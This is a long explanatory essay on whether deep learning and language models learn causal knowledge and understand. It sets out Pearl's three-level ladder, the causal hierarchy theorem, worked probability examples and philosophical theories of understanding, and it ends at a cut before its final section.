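# Deep Learning, Causal Knowledge and Understanding

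## What the dispute is about

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which developers train neural networks, which are large adjustable mathematical functions, on examples instead of writing rules by hand. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all rely on it. Critics argue that these networks learn only which things tend to occur together, cannot tell causes from correlations, and therefore do not understand what they predict. The best-known critic is Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, largely for methods that let machines reason with probabilities. Other researchers reply that a network trained to predict well enough will come to represent the processes that produce its data.

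### How developers train and test a network

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and puts out numbers, such as the probability that the photograph contains a cat. The output depends on the network's parameters, or weights, which training adjusts.

To see how training adjusts a weight, suppose a forecaster predicts rainfall in millimetres by multiplying the barometer's fall over the last three hours, in hectopascals, by a weight w, which starts at 0.5. One day the barometer falls by 4, so the prediction is 2 mm, but 6 mm of rain arrives. The squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × 4 × (2 − 6) = −32, so a larger w would have given a smaller error. With a step size of 0.01, the training procedure moves w against the slope, from 0.5 to 0.82. The prediction for the same day is now 3.28 mm and the squared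 error about 7.4. Such corrections over thousands of days bring w close to the value with the smallest average error.

A deep network has millions or billions of weights, arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. These functions let a large enough network approximate almost any curve; without them, the whole network would amount to a single weighted sum. The idea of adjusting weights is old. Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusted the weights on various features of a board position as it played, as Pearl recalled in *Turing Award Winner*, a podcast interview with Ryan Peterman from the summer of 2026. Pearl counts the program as the first machine learning.

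Chatbots run on language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Training raises the probability of the token that did come next in the training text. Developers then train the model further on human ratings of its answers and on tasks whose results they can check.

A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so a small error on them is little evidence that it will predict well on new ones. Developers therefore hold some examples back and measure the error on those. A network that does well on the training examples and badly on the held-out ones has overfitted. But the held-out examples usually come from the same source as the rest, such as the same hospital or the same ten years of weather records. So a good score on them is evidence that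 the network will predict well while conditions stay the same, but much weaker evidence about what happens once somebody changes those conditions.

### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Suppose the barometer forecaster passes its test. Its owner then pushes the needle up by hand, hoping for a dry wedding day. The forecast improves, but it still rains.

The forecaster worked because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, so the needle's position predicts the weather without influencing it. The pattern in the records is an association, a statistical dependence between variables in observational data. P(rain | needle low), the probability of rain given that the needle is low, is high. The owner needed to know the effect of an intervention, which sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. Pearl writes the probability of rain if somebody forces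 the needle down as P(rain | do(needle low)), and it equals the ordinary chance of rain. Another century of records would not have helped the owner, because they too would have covered only days when nobody touched the needle.

Pearl has used the barometer as an example for years, partly because an ordinary equation relating the needle to the storm can be read in either direction and so leaves out the direction of causation. People don't make the mistake of thinking that moving the needle would change the weather, because they know roughly how a barometer works. When they lack that kind of knowledge, the same mistake is easy to make and hard to notice.

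### The charge of 2018

Pearl set out the technical form of his complaint in January 2018 in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. He sorts questions into three ascending levels, which are associations, interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case had something been different). He argues that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. For example, a shop can learn from its sales records that customers who buy toothpaste tend also to buy floss, but not what will happen if it doubles the price of toothpaste, because earlier price rises happened in different circumstances and customers may react differently to this one.

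On this view, deep learning belongs on the bottom level, alongside the curve fitting of a statistics textbook. Some researchers had objected to this comparison because curve fitting aims for the closest fit, whereas people who train deep networks take great care not to overfit. Pearl answered that a system stays on the level of association if it optimises any property of the observed data, however sophisticated, without reference to the world outside the data. His claim is about what goes into the system, so if it holds, a bigger network or a cleverer training procedure will not lift the system above that level.

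The phrase that stuck came in May, when Pearl said in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting." He said he was still impressed, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems. But he wanted to know what came next, such as a robot scientist that plans experiments and answers open questions. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) put the point more bluntly in the *Wall Street Journal* the same month, writing that a learning program cannot tell whether the rooster's crowing makes the sun rise or the other way around.

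Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher, thought the charge was useful but overstated. In *ML beyond Curve Fitting* (2018), he pointed out that the charge overlooks reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts. Such a system intervenes and records the result rather than only observing.

In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) describes what he wants in place of curve fitting. He contrasts "data fitting", which he says rests on faith that rational decisions can be found in the data themselves, with "data interpreting", which uses data to help work out the processes that generated them. He gives three arguments for data interpreting. First, new data are often too sparse to learn from without a prior model, as when COVID-19 broke out and health authorities had to act on scattered, unreliable figures. Second, knowledge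 stored in the right form can be reused in many later tasks without being rediscovered. Third, the people who receive a system's conclusions think in terms of cause and effect. Pearl also describes a disagreement with Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, over whether machine learning should contain causal inference or the reverse. One option is to treat causal reasoning as a special inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the same data. Pearl would rather treat machine learning as a supplement to causal inference.

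### What language models changed

In January 2018 Pearl wrote that no learning machine in operation could answer a question about an intervention that was new to it, such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" Five years later anyone could type that question into ChatGPT and get a sensible reply.

Pearl took this seriously. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), he told the science writer Dana Mackenzie, co-author of his popular book *The Book of Why*, that he had had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for data that consist of text. People write about causes, experiments and what might have happened, and a program trained on their writing can repeat it without ever having access to the underlying data. Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from the book. A captain signals, two riflemen fire and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had not fired?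 After some digressions and a good deal of prompting, the program gave what Pearl called an A+ answer, that the prisoner would still have died because the second rifleman's shot was enough.

Pearl still denied that the program had a causal model. He said that if it were given a problem with the same structure about inoculations, the prompting would have to start from scratch. This prediction could be tested, but Pearl reported no test, and he was talking about a 2023 program. He made some concession to reinforcement learning, which he placed at "level one and three-fourths". He argued that a machine that has played many games of chess has learned which of two moves wins more often but can infer nothing about a third move it has never tried. Chess is a poor example for his argument, because modern chess networks routinely score positions that no earlier game has reached. But Pearl can fairly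 say that nothing guarantees such extrapolation when the world, unlike a chessboard, has hidden causes.

By 2026 Pearl was putting his position more carefully. He told Peterman that language models "do not violate the restriction of the ladder" (his three levels of question), because their input already comes from the higher levels. They summarise models of the world that human authors built. His reasoning is the same as in 2023, although he said then that the restrictions no longer held for text. The theorem limits what follows from a given kind of input, and the input turned out to be richer than he had assumed. In January he had given Sam Harris the example of a hospital, in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026). A language model works from what physicians, who already have a model of the disease, wrote about the treatment records, rather than from the records themselves. Pearl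 said that more data and computing power will not remove that dependence. He nevertheless called the technology a step towards human-level AI, and told Peterman that he saw no obstacle to getting there by joining language models to a calculus of interventions and counterfactuals.

Pearl also proposed a test in which a system gets raw data on patients, smoking and cancer and can run experiments, but cannot read the articles on the Internet. He expects today's models to fail. Human scientists do not meet this standard either, since they too learn most of their causal knowledge from teachers and books, as Pearl remarked in 2023. He answers with the example of a baby in a crib, who finds out which toys make a noise without reading anything. But he also believes that babies are born with a causal template, so the baby does not start from raw data alone.

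Despite all this, the slogans of 2018 are still repeated. *The Book of Why* credited deep learning with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". Axios repeated the line in *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines*, and Afifi-Sabet's *QOTD* (2026) ran it as TechRadar's quotation of the day in November 2026. Philosophers also still build on the older view. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) starts from the premise, drawn from Pearl, that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations.

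### The reply: what fitting might produce

Much of the resistance is to the word "just" in the claim that a language model is just a pattern matcher. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that the description is partly true, but objects that it also implies things that have not been proved, for instance that the model has only memorised its training examples and cannot cope with anything unlike them.

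Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the point with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. Likewise, we can know that a network was trained to predict the next token without knowing what it computes to do so. The essay's example is a study by researchers at Anthropic of how the company's model, Claude, predicts where a line of text will break. They found that Claude represents the relevant quantities as helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotation. This is very different from counting which words tend to precede a line break, so the finding supports the general claim about mechanisms. It doesn't settle the claim about causal models, because the mechanism is far from being a causal model of anything.

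Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, went further in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that to predict the next token well enough, a system has to understand the reality that led somebody to write it. The AGI Friday newsletter's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* applies this argument to Pearl's example of the doctor's notes. According to the article, a weak model fills in "fever" after "cough" because the two words often appear together. To keep getting more accurate, a model must at some point build a theory of the disease, and it can then predict how patients will fare and which medicine will help them.

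The last step is doubtful. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. The notes will then associate the drug with death, and so will a perfect predictor of the notes, even if the drug saves lives. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. To learn what the drug does, the network would have to separate its effect from that of severity, and the notes may or may not contain enough information to do so. Sutskever and Pearl could therefore both be right, because good prediction could require a rich internal model that still doesn't give the effects of treatment. Sutskever has since become more guarded. In November 2025 he suggested to Patel that models generalise inadequately, which might help to explain why they do better in evaluations than in real use.

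### Three questions

As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI, so people now dispute what its success shows rather than whether it succeeds.

"Does AI understand?" can mean at least three things, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

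- Does the system itself understand its subject?
- Do the people who use it come to understand the subject?
- Does the system answer causal questions correctly?

Whether a system understands a subject is a separate question from whether it helps people understand it. A student can learn pharmacology from a printed drug reference, which gives correct answers about what a drug does, but nobody thinks the book understands medicine. A network that forecasts storms accurately without explaining them may leave its users as ignorant of storms as before, whether or not the network itself understands them. Pearl's argument about users concerns their understanding rather than the machine's. He argues that a conclusion has to reach people in the language of cause and effect if they are to make sense of it, however the machine arrived at it.

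Whether the system itself understands depends on what understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that. Pearl (2020), in *The Domestication of Causal Reasoning*, applies the term "Deep Understanding" to any system that can handle all three levels of question. He admits that this may look like cheating, since it makes what causal models can do the standard for every other system. The definition ties a system's understanding closely to its answers, yet Pearl says that a program that gave an A+ answer about a firing squad has no causal model.

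Pearl reconciles the two by arguing, as he told Peterman, that correct answers are good evidence of a model when there is no easier way to produce them. If someone can leave each of ten yes-or-no variables alone, force it to "yes" or force it to "no", there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Twenty variables have about 3.5 billion, not counting counterfactual questions. No machine could store all the answers for a large system, so one that gets them right must be working them out from a compact representation. In Pearl's view, a language model has an easier way, because it can reuse answers that people have already worked out.

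A finding in Akiba's *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs* (2026) fits this suspicion. Akiba gave a language model the same numerical evidence twice, once with meaningful variable names and once with codes. The model reliably picked the correct causal structure when the variables had meaningful names, but with codes it often picked a wrong one or wavered between several, even though its explanations still read smoothly.

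## Why observational data alone do not settle causal questions

After Akiba replaced the variable names with codes, the language model had only numbers to work with. Such numbers often fit several causal accounts equally well, and then no person or machine can tell from the numbers alone which account is right. Proving this requires a definition of a causal account that is precise enough to compute with.

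### Structural causal models

Pearl's definition is the structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable arises from its direct causes and from unobserved factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write it as a list of four things, ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩:

- U is a set of background variables, whose values come from outside the model.
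- V is a set of variables whose values the model determines.
- F contains one function for each variable in V. The function computes the variable's value from its direct causes, or parents, and its background variables: vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ).
- P(U) is a probability distribution over the background variables. All the randomness in the model comes from here.

The sign ← means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so for the barometer we write needle ← pressure, not pressure ← needle. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects. Bareinboim and colleagues consider only models without loops, so the values of the background variables determine all the other variables.

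Their simplest example has two hidden dice and a display that shows only their sum, X ← U₁ + U₂, and their difference, Y ← U₁ − U₂. Each of Pearl's three levels corresponds to a different calculation with these equations.

**Association.** The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of all the background settings that lead to it. The dice are equal in 6 of the 36 possible rolls, so P(Y = 0) = 1/6. A sum of 2 requires two ones, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1.

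An intervention on X replaces its function with a constant and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. We then add up the probabilities again. If somebody rigs the display to show a sum of 2, the dice do not change, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is still 1/6.

To answer a **counterfactual** question, we use what happened to narrow down the background variables, replace the function for X, and compute the outcome with the inferred background variables. If the display showed a sum of 3 and a difference of 1, the dice were 2 and 1. If somebody had rigged the sum to read 2, the difference would still have been 1.

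All three calculations are routine when the full model is known. But scientists rarely know the equations, and have to try to infer them from the data the equations generated.

### Two models with the same observations

Suppose a long record contains two variables, X and Y. Each equals 1 half the time, and the two agree in 80% of cases. Here are two models that could have produced the record.

In the direct model, X is a fair coin flip, and Y copies X with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the opposite value. In the common-cause model, a hidden fair coin flip U sets X to its own value, and Y follows the same rule but copies U instead of X. Since X always equals U, Y agrees with X just as often as in the direct model.

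| | Direct model | Common-cause model |
|---|---|---|
| P(X = 1, Y = 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P(X = 1, Y = 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(X = 0, Y = 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(X = 0, Y = 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The models differ only in the last row. In the direct model, Y still depends on X when X is forced to 1, so Y equals 1 with probability 0.8. In the common-cause model, forcing X to 1 means that X no longer depends on U, which remains a fair coin. Y then equals 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as without the intervention.

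A network that learns to predict Y from X will arrive at the correct value, 0.8, under either model. More data will not distinguish the models, because more data only make the network's estimates of the first four rows more precise.

The record does limit the possible effects of the intervention. In half the cases, X was already 1, so forcing it to 1 changes nothing. These cases contribute 0.4 to the probability that Y = 1. In the other half, X was 0, and the record doesn't show what Y would have been if X had been 1. These cases could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. So P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) lies between 0.4 and 0.9, a range too wide to show whether the intervention makes Y = 1 more or less likely.

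In a 2019 review of *The Book of Why* for Boston Review, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives an everyday example. Suppose red cars have more accidents each year than other cars. Perhaps other drivers misjudge the speed of red objects, in which case a cautious buyer should choose another colour. Or perhaps thrill-seekers like red cars, or people who buy them drive more, in which case the colour makes no difference to safety. Recording the distance each car travels would help to test the last explanation, but it would not show whether an unmeasured trait, such as thrill-seeking, was responsible.

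### Two models with the same experiments

An experimenter who sets X by flipping a coin will soon find out which of the two models is right. But some models that predict the same observational data also predict the same results for every experiment.

Let X and U be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. In the no-effect model, Y ← U. In the mixed-effect model, Y ← X xor U, so Y is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1. Forcing X to 0 in the mixed-effect model makes Y equal to U, and forcing X to 1 makes Y the opposite of U. Y is a fair coin flip in both cases, just as it is in the no-effect model. Forcing Y to some value doesn't affect X in either model. So every possible experiment on X and Y gives the same distribution of results in both models.

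Bareinboim and colleagues give an equivalent example in which X is a treatment and Y is recovery. If a patient took the treatment and died (X = 1, Y = 0), the no-effect model implies that U was 0 and the patient would have died anyway, while the mixed-effect model implies that U was 1 and the patient would have lived without the treatment. In the mixed-effect model, the treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half, so its average effect is zero.

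A randomised trial cannot reveal this, because each patient is in only one of the two groups. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with a bet. A player is offered $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, calls heads and loses. On average, calling heads is as good as calling tails, but this player would have won by calling tails. The bet has the same structure as the mixed-effect model, and we are sure of the counterfactual only because we know the rules. Someone who saw only the calls and payouts could not rule out a machine that pays out at random, whatever the player calls.

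### The causal hierarchy theorem

It would be reassuring if such pairs were rare accidents. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that they are the normal case.

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals almost never collapse. For a given model, the intervention level collapses to the association level if every other model with the same observational probabilities also has the same probabilities under every intervention. Likewise, the counterfactual level collapses to the intervention level if every model that agrees with the given one on all experiments also agrees with it on all counterfactuals.

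"Almost never" here means exactly that the models with a collapse form a set of measure zero. Measure generalises length and volume. A single point on a line has length zero, and a dart thrown at the line has zero probability of hitting exactly that point, although the point exists. Similarly, a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having a collapse.

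In exceptional cases, experiments determine every counterfactual. For example, if X is a fair coin and Y always takes the value of X, the outcome for a given X never varies. Such cases have measure zero, but they may include common mechanisms such as light switches, because real mechanisms aren't drawn at random. The exceptions concern only the step from experiments to counterfactuals. Observations alone never determine the effects of all interventions, even in these cases.

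The proof has two parts, one for each step.

To show that observations do not determine the effects of interventions, Bareinboim and colleagues take any model and construct a rival that produces the same observations. If intervening on one variable changes another in the original model, the rival can have a single hidden variable that sets all the observed variables at once, in the combinations and proportions found in the data. No observed variable in the rival affects any other, so intervening on one leaves the rest unchanged. The common-cause coin model is an example.

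A causal effect need not produce a correlation either. If interventions in the original model have no effects, the rival model can contain an effect that never shows up in observation. In one of their examples, treatment and recovery are statistically independent, but giving everybody the treatment would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4. This effect is not observed because the quarter of patients whom the treatment would save never ordinarily get it.

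For the step from experiments to counterfactuals, the rival model takes more care to construct because it has to match the original under every intervention. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, give a small example equivalent to the following. In the original model, half the patients recover whether or not they get the treatment, and half die either way. The rival changes a small share ε of all patients from each half, so that those from the first half recover only with the treatment and those from the second half only without it. The recovery rate is still (1/2 − ε) + ε = 1/2 in both arms of any trial, but the treatment now determines whether a share 2ε of the patients recover, where before it made no difference to anyone. With ε = 1/2, the no-effect model becomes the mixed-effect model. The general proof makes a similar small change and requires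 only some randomness in how the variables relate.

Ibeling and Icard, two of the four researchers who proved the theorem, also proved a topological version, which replaces "measure zero" with "meager". They showed that the cases in which experiments fix all counterfactuals form a meager set, meaning a union of countably many pieces, each full of holes at every scale.

Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis verifiable if there are statistical tests that are sure to accept it eventually when it is true, and that keep the risk of wrongly accepting it below a set limit. A hypothesis that holds only on a meager set is not verifiable. For example, no finite sample can confirm that a probability is exactly zero and not one in a trillion. So if an assumption is strong enough to yield all counterfactuals from experiments, no amount of experimenting can verify it, even if we know the order in which the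 variables occur.

### How a causal graph closes the gap

Scientists nevertheless draw causal conclusions from observational data, often correctly, by adding assumptions that rule out the rival models. Another example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how.

In an imaginary population, some people have a natural resistance to a disease. The resistance helps them survive and usually gives them high blood pressure. Doctors see the blood pressure but not the resistance, and they prescribe a drug mostly to patients whose blood pressure is high. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't.

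The drug looks excellent, but resistance is a confounder. Nearly three quarters of the patients on the drug have high blood pressure, against about 3% of the others, so the treated group consists largely of people with resistance. The equations give these survival rates within each blood pressure group:

| | Share of all patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
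| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

If everybody took the drug, overall survival would be the average of the groups' survival rates, weighted by each group's share of the whole population: 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 = 0.25. If nobody took it, overall survival would be 0.2375 × 0.7 + 0.7625 × 0.307 = 0.40. The doctors are right to give the drug to patients with high blood pressure. But an official who saw that 74% of patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who didn't, and prescribed it to everybody would cut overall survival from 44% to 25%.

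The calculation is an adjustment for blood pressure. With Z for blood pressure, X for the drug and Y for survival, the formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

Every term on the right-hand side comes from observational data, and the causal graph justifies the equality. First, blood pressure affects the prescription and not the reverse, so forcing everybody to take the drug doesn't change the distribution P(z). Second, resistance affects the prescription only through blood pressure. Among patients with the same blood pressure, those who take the drug are therefore no more likely to have resistance than those who don't, so a direct comparison between them is fair even without measuring resistance.

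If the doctors also relied on something they did not record, such as how ill the patient looked, the second step would fail. The formula would still produce a number, and the records might not show that it was wrong. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes assumptions of this kind as generally untestable in practice. A graph makes them explicit, so that a physician can dispute them.

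Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for turning expressions with do() into expressions without it, extends the method to more complicated graphs. It is complete, which means that if a graph and the available data determine an effect, a formula for it can be derived with these rules. If no such derivation exists, the effect is not identifiable, and at least two models fit both the graph and the data but give different values for the effect. For the first pair of coins, a graph with an arrow from X to Y and no hidden common cause excludes the common-cause model, so the effect is 0.8. If the graph also allows a hidden common cause, the effect is not identifiable.

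### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem applies only when a learner has data solely from a lower level and has no grounds for excluding any model.

A learner with experimental data can estimate the effects of the interventions it has tried, but it may not be able to infer the effects of intervening on other variables. Without further assumptions, experiments also do not settle counterfactual questions, however many the learner runs.

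A learner can answer causal questions without experiments if it has suitable assumptions, which need not take the form of a graph. Ibeling and Icard mention, for example, that observational data determine the entire model when there are no hidden common causes, every function is linear, and the noise is not normally distributed. A learning procedure may also favour certain models even if nobody has written down a causal assumption, and if those models happen to match the world, its causal answers will be right. The theorem implies only that causal conclusions require some information beyond the observational data.

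Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their result as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. A collapse would require the lower level to settle every causal question, so even without a collapse it may settle some of them. Models that agree on the observations may also agree on some of the interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) therefore treats the gap as a matter of degree and measures how far one has to go beyond the observations to resolve it.

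The theorem also applies to a statistician with unlimited time and data, so it is not specific to neural networks. An argument from the theorem to the limits of deep learning therefore needs a further premise about what data and assumptions a network has.

### Doubts about counterfactuals

Some critics accept that correlation is not causation but doubt Pearl's account of the higher levels. Maudlin thinks there are only two levels, because nobody can think about causes without also thinking about counterfactuals. Someone holding a precious lamp over a stone floor doesn't let go to swat a fly buzzing around their head, because they know the lamp would fall and break. They must then also accept that if they had let go, it would have broken.

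Pearl replied in *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019), on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice. He wrote that people can describe interventions with counterfactuals but don't have to. For averages over a population, erasing arrows in a graph is enough, and researchers can check the result with a randomised trial. But some counterfactuals, such as whether a drug caused Joe's death, can't be expressed with do().

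The coin examples support Pearl's view. Maudlin's lamp example is convincing because a lamp dropped on stone practically always breaks. Experiments can settle counterfactuals in deterministic cases like this, but such cases are exceptional. When outcomes vary, someone can know the result of every experiment and still not know whether a particular patient would have lived.

Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, or test assumptions about it, even though causal conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that mistaken assumptions do harm only if the conclusions have practical consequences, and those consequences provide a test. For Pearl, saying that someone's headache went away because of an aspirin is shorthand for predicting that aspirin is more likely than average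 to help that person next time. Researchers could check such predictions by following people through many headaches, provided that those people's characteristics stay the same.

Pearl's test depends on that proviso, and it also requires a patient who is still alive. If U is a lasting trait, treating the same person in one episode of illness and not in the next will distinguish the no-effect model from the mixed-effect model, because the outcome changes only in the mixed-effect model. But if U is a matter of luck and is determined afresh in every episode, both models produce only random outcomes, and no series of trials can separate them.

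Beckers (2025) argues in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that the whole dispute depends on whether such hidden factors exist. Pearl assumes that chance always reflects our ignorance of factors that determine the outcome, and Dawid denies this. Beckers sides with Dawid, arguing that even simple cases lead to models containing chance that no realistic hidden variable can remove. But he thinks counterfactuals still make sense in such models. He argues that if a model leaves out no causes, a person's outcome with the treatment and the same person's outcome without it must be statistically independent. If recovery after a treatment really is a coin flip, this rule implies that the patient who died would have had a one in two chance of surviving without it, compared with zero in the no-effect model and one in the mixed-effect model.

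Dawid and Musio hold, much as Dawid did in 2000, that people need counterfactuals to decide what caused a particular outcome, but not to predict what an action will do. "I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me," Dawid said in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023). Dawid and Musio's example is a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court may know that a particular woman took the drug and developed diabetes. There is then nothing left to predict, and the only open question is whether the drug caused her diabetes. Dawid and Musio think the answer will usually remain partly arbitrary, although data can put limits on it.

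Experiments can answer some counterfactual questions. Yang and Bareinboim discuss a procedure for this, called counterfactual randomisation, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*. In a diet trial, for example, researchers first find out which diet each person would choose, and then assign diets at random. This shows how people who would have chosen one diet fare on the other, which an ordinary trial does not. But no randomised experiment can show how many patients would recover with a treatment and die without it, because that would require seeing both outcomes in the same person.

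## What understanding is and whether it requires knowing causes

Pearl's "Deep Understanding" includes being able to answer counterfactual questions, so a doctor could know the result of every possible experiment on a drug and still lack it. Philosophers have proposed other standards, and they disagree about whether understanding something always requires knowing its causes.

Most of the debate concerns understanding why something is the case. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, separates this from other things people call understanding. The debate covers Darwin's understanding of why species are adapted to their environments, but not understanding Greek or understanding how to stuff animals. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, also sets aside understanding *that* something is the case. You can be fully aware that the cat is on the mat without knowing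 how it got there.

### Grasping a correct explanation

Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, traces one simple view of understanding back at least to Aristotle. On this view, you understand why the coffee spilled when you know what caused the spill.

Khalifa and Strevens base understanding on explanations, whereas Aristotle based it on causes. Khalifa holds that people understand why something is so if they know a correct explanation of it, and understand it better as they learn more and better explanations. Strevens holds that a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it.

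To show that grasping takes more than knowing, Strevens describes someone who knows Newton's laws and has heard from a reliable source that they imply Kepler's laws of planetary motion. This person knows every part of the explanation but can't see how Kepler's laws follow from Newton's, and so, Strevens says, doesn't understand Kepler's laws. Khalifa would say the person understands them a little, as he says of students who have learned an explanation by rote.

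The explanation must also be correct. Creationists who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year may grasp their account perfectly, but they don't understand how the canyon formed. Strevens does not require every statement in an explanation to be literally true, because scientists learn a lot from simplified models. The standard model of a gas leaves out the long-range forces between molecules. Strevens interprets this omission as the claim that these forces make no difference to the approximate relation between pressure and volume, which is true.

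Strevens's condition is hard to apply to a machine because he does not say what grasping is. He calls it "the fundamental relation between mind and world" and leaves its nature to others. He also leaves open what an explanation is, pointing out that his view fits several theories. According to some of them, an explanation describes causes, but according to one that Wesley Salmon put forward in 1970, it is a table of statistical information. This difference matters for the dispute about deep learning because a system that learns only associations could compile such a table.

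### The flagpole and its shadow

Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation dominated the mid-twentieth century, held that we explain an event by deducing it from a law and a statement of the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a metal bar that rusts. We can deduce that the bar will rust from its composition, the moisture in the air and a law relating both to rust.

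The best-known objection, which philosophers usually credit to Sylvain Bromberger, involves a flagpole. When the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan θ, so at 45 degrees a ten-metre pole has a ten-metre shadow. The pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines imply the shadow's length and explain it. We can also use the equation to deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length. This deduction is just as valid and uses the same law, but nobody thinks the pole is ten metres tall because of its shadow.

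Like the barometer equation, this equation leaves out the direction of causation. A learner with thousands of records of pole height, shadow length and sun angle could predict any one of the three from the other two without having any reason to think that the pole's height causes the shadow's length.

James Woodward's theory restores the direction of explanation. He requires an explanation to show what would have happened if things had been different. Someone therefore understands why a variable has its value if they can say how that value would change under interventions on the factors that explain it. Sawing the pole in half would halve the length of the shadow, but shortening the shadow by building a platform where it falls would not change the pole's height.

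How much we must know to meet Woodward's condition depends on what we are trying to understand. Knowing the effects of interventions is enough to understand why a treatment raises the average recovery rate. To understand why a particular treated patient died, we would need to know whether that patient would have survived without the treatment, which a trial may not establish. This seems right, because if the treatment killed the patient, a doctor who doesn't know this can hardly understand the death.

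### Skill, theory and catching a ball

Other philosophers think understanding is an ability. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict what a change in one part will do to the rest.

In Henk de Regt's version, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. For example, someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can work out that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

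Strevens objects to one form of this requirement, that people must be able to construct the explanation themselves. Many of us understand the tides but could not have worked out the explanation from the physics of gravity. Strevens regards the ability to do so as strong evidence of understanding, but not as necessary for it. He agrees that people must see how the phenomenon follows from the explanation, which is itself a modest ability, so the two views are closer than they look.

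A person who can catch a ball but knows no physics has no theory of the ball's flight, so De Regt's condition rules out scientific understanding of it. Khalifa would treat catching like riding a bicycle, which many people can do although far fewer understand the physics that makes it possible. The philosopher David Freeborn (2026) is more generous in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, pointing out that even a physicist does not solve Newton's equations while catching a ball. Freeborn argues that the physicist's brain must contain an implicit model of the ball's path and that this amounts to some understanding of its motion, although the model would probably fail on the moon.

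But a catcher may not need a model of the ball's path. Without air resistance, a ball that stays in the air for a time T and travels horizontally at speed v has a height of ½gt(T − t) at time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). For somebody standing at the landing point, the tangent of the angle at which they look up at the ball is the height divided by the distance. This equals gt/2v, so it grows at a constant rate. A fielder can therefore catch the ball by running so that this tangent keeps growing at a constant rate, without working out where the ball will land. This makes catching a ball only weak evidence that someone has a model of its path. Similarly, a network's success at a task is only weak evidence that it has a model of the processes involved.

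### Understanding without explanation

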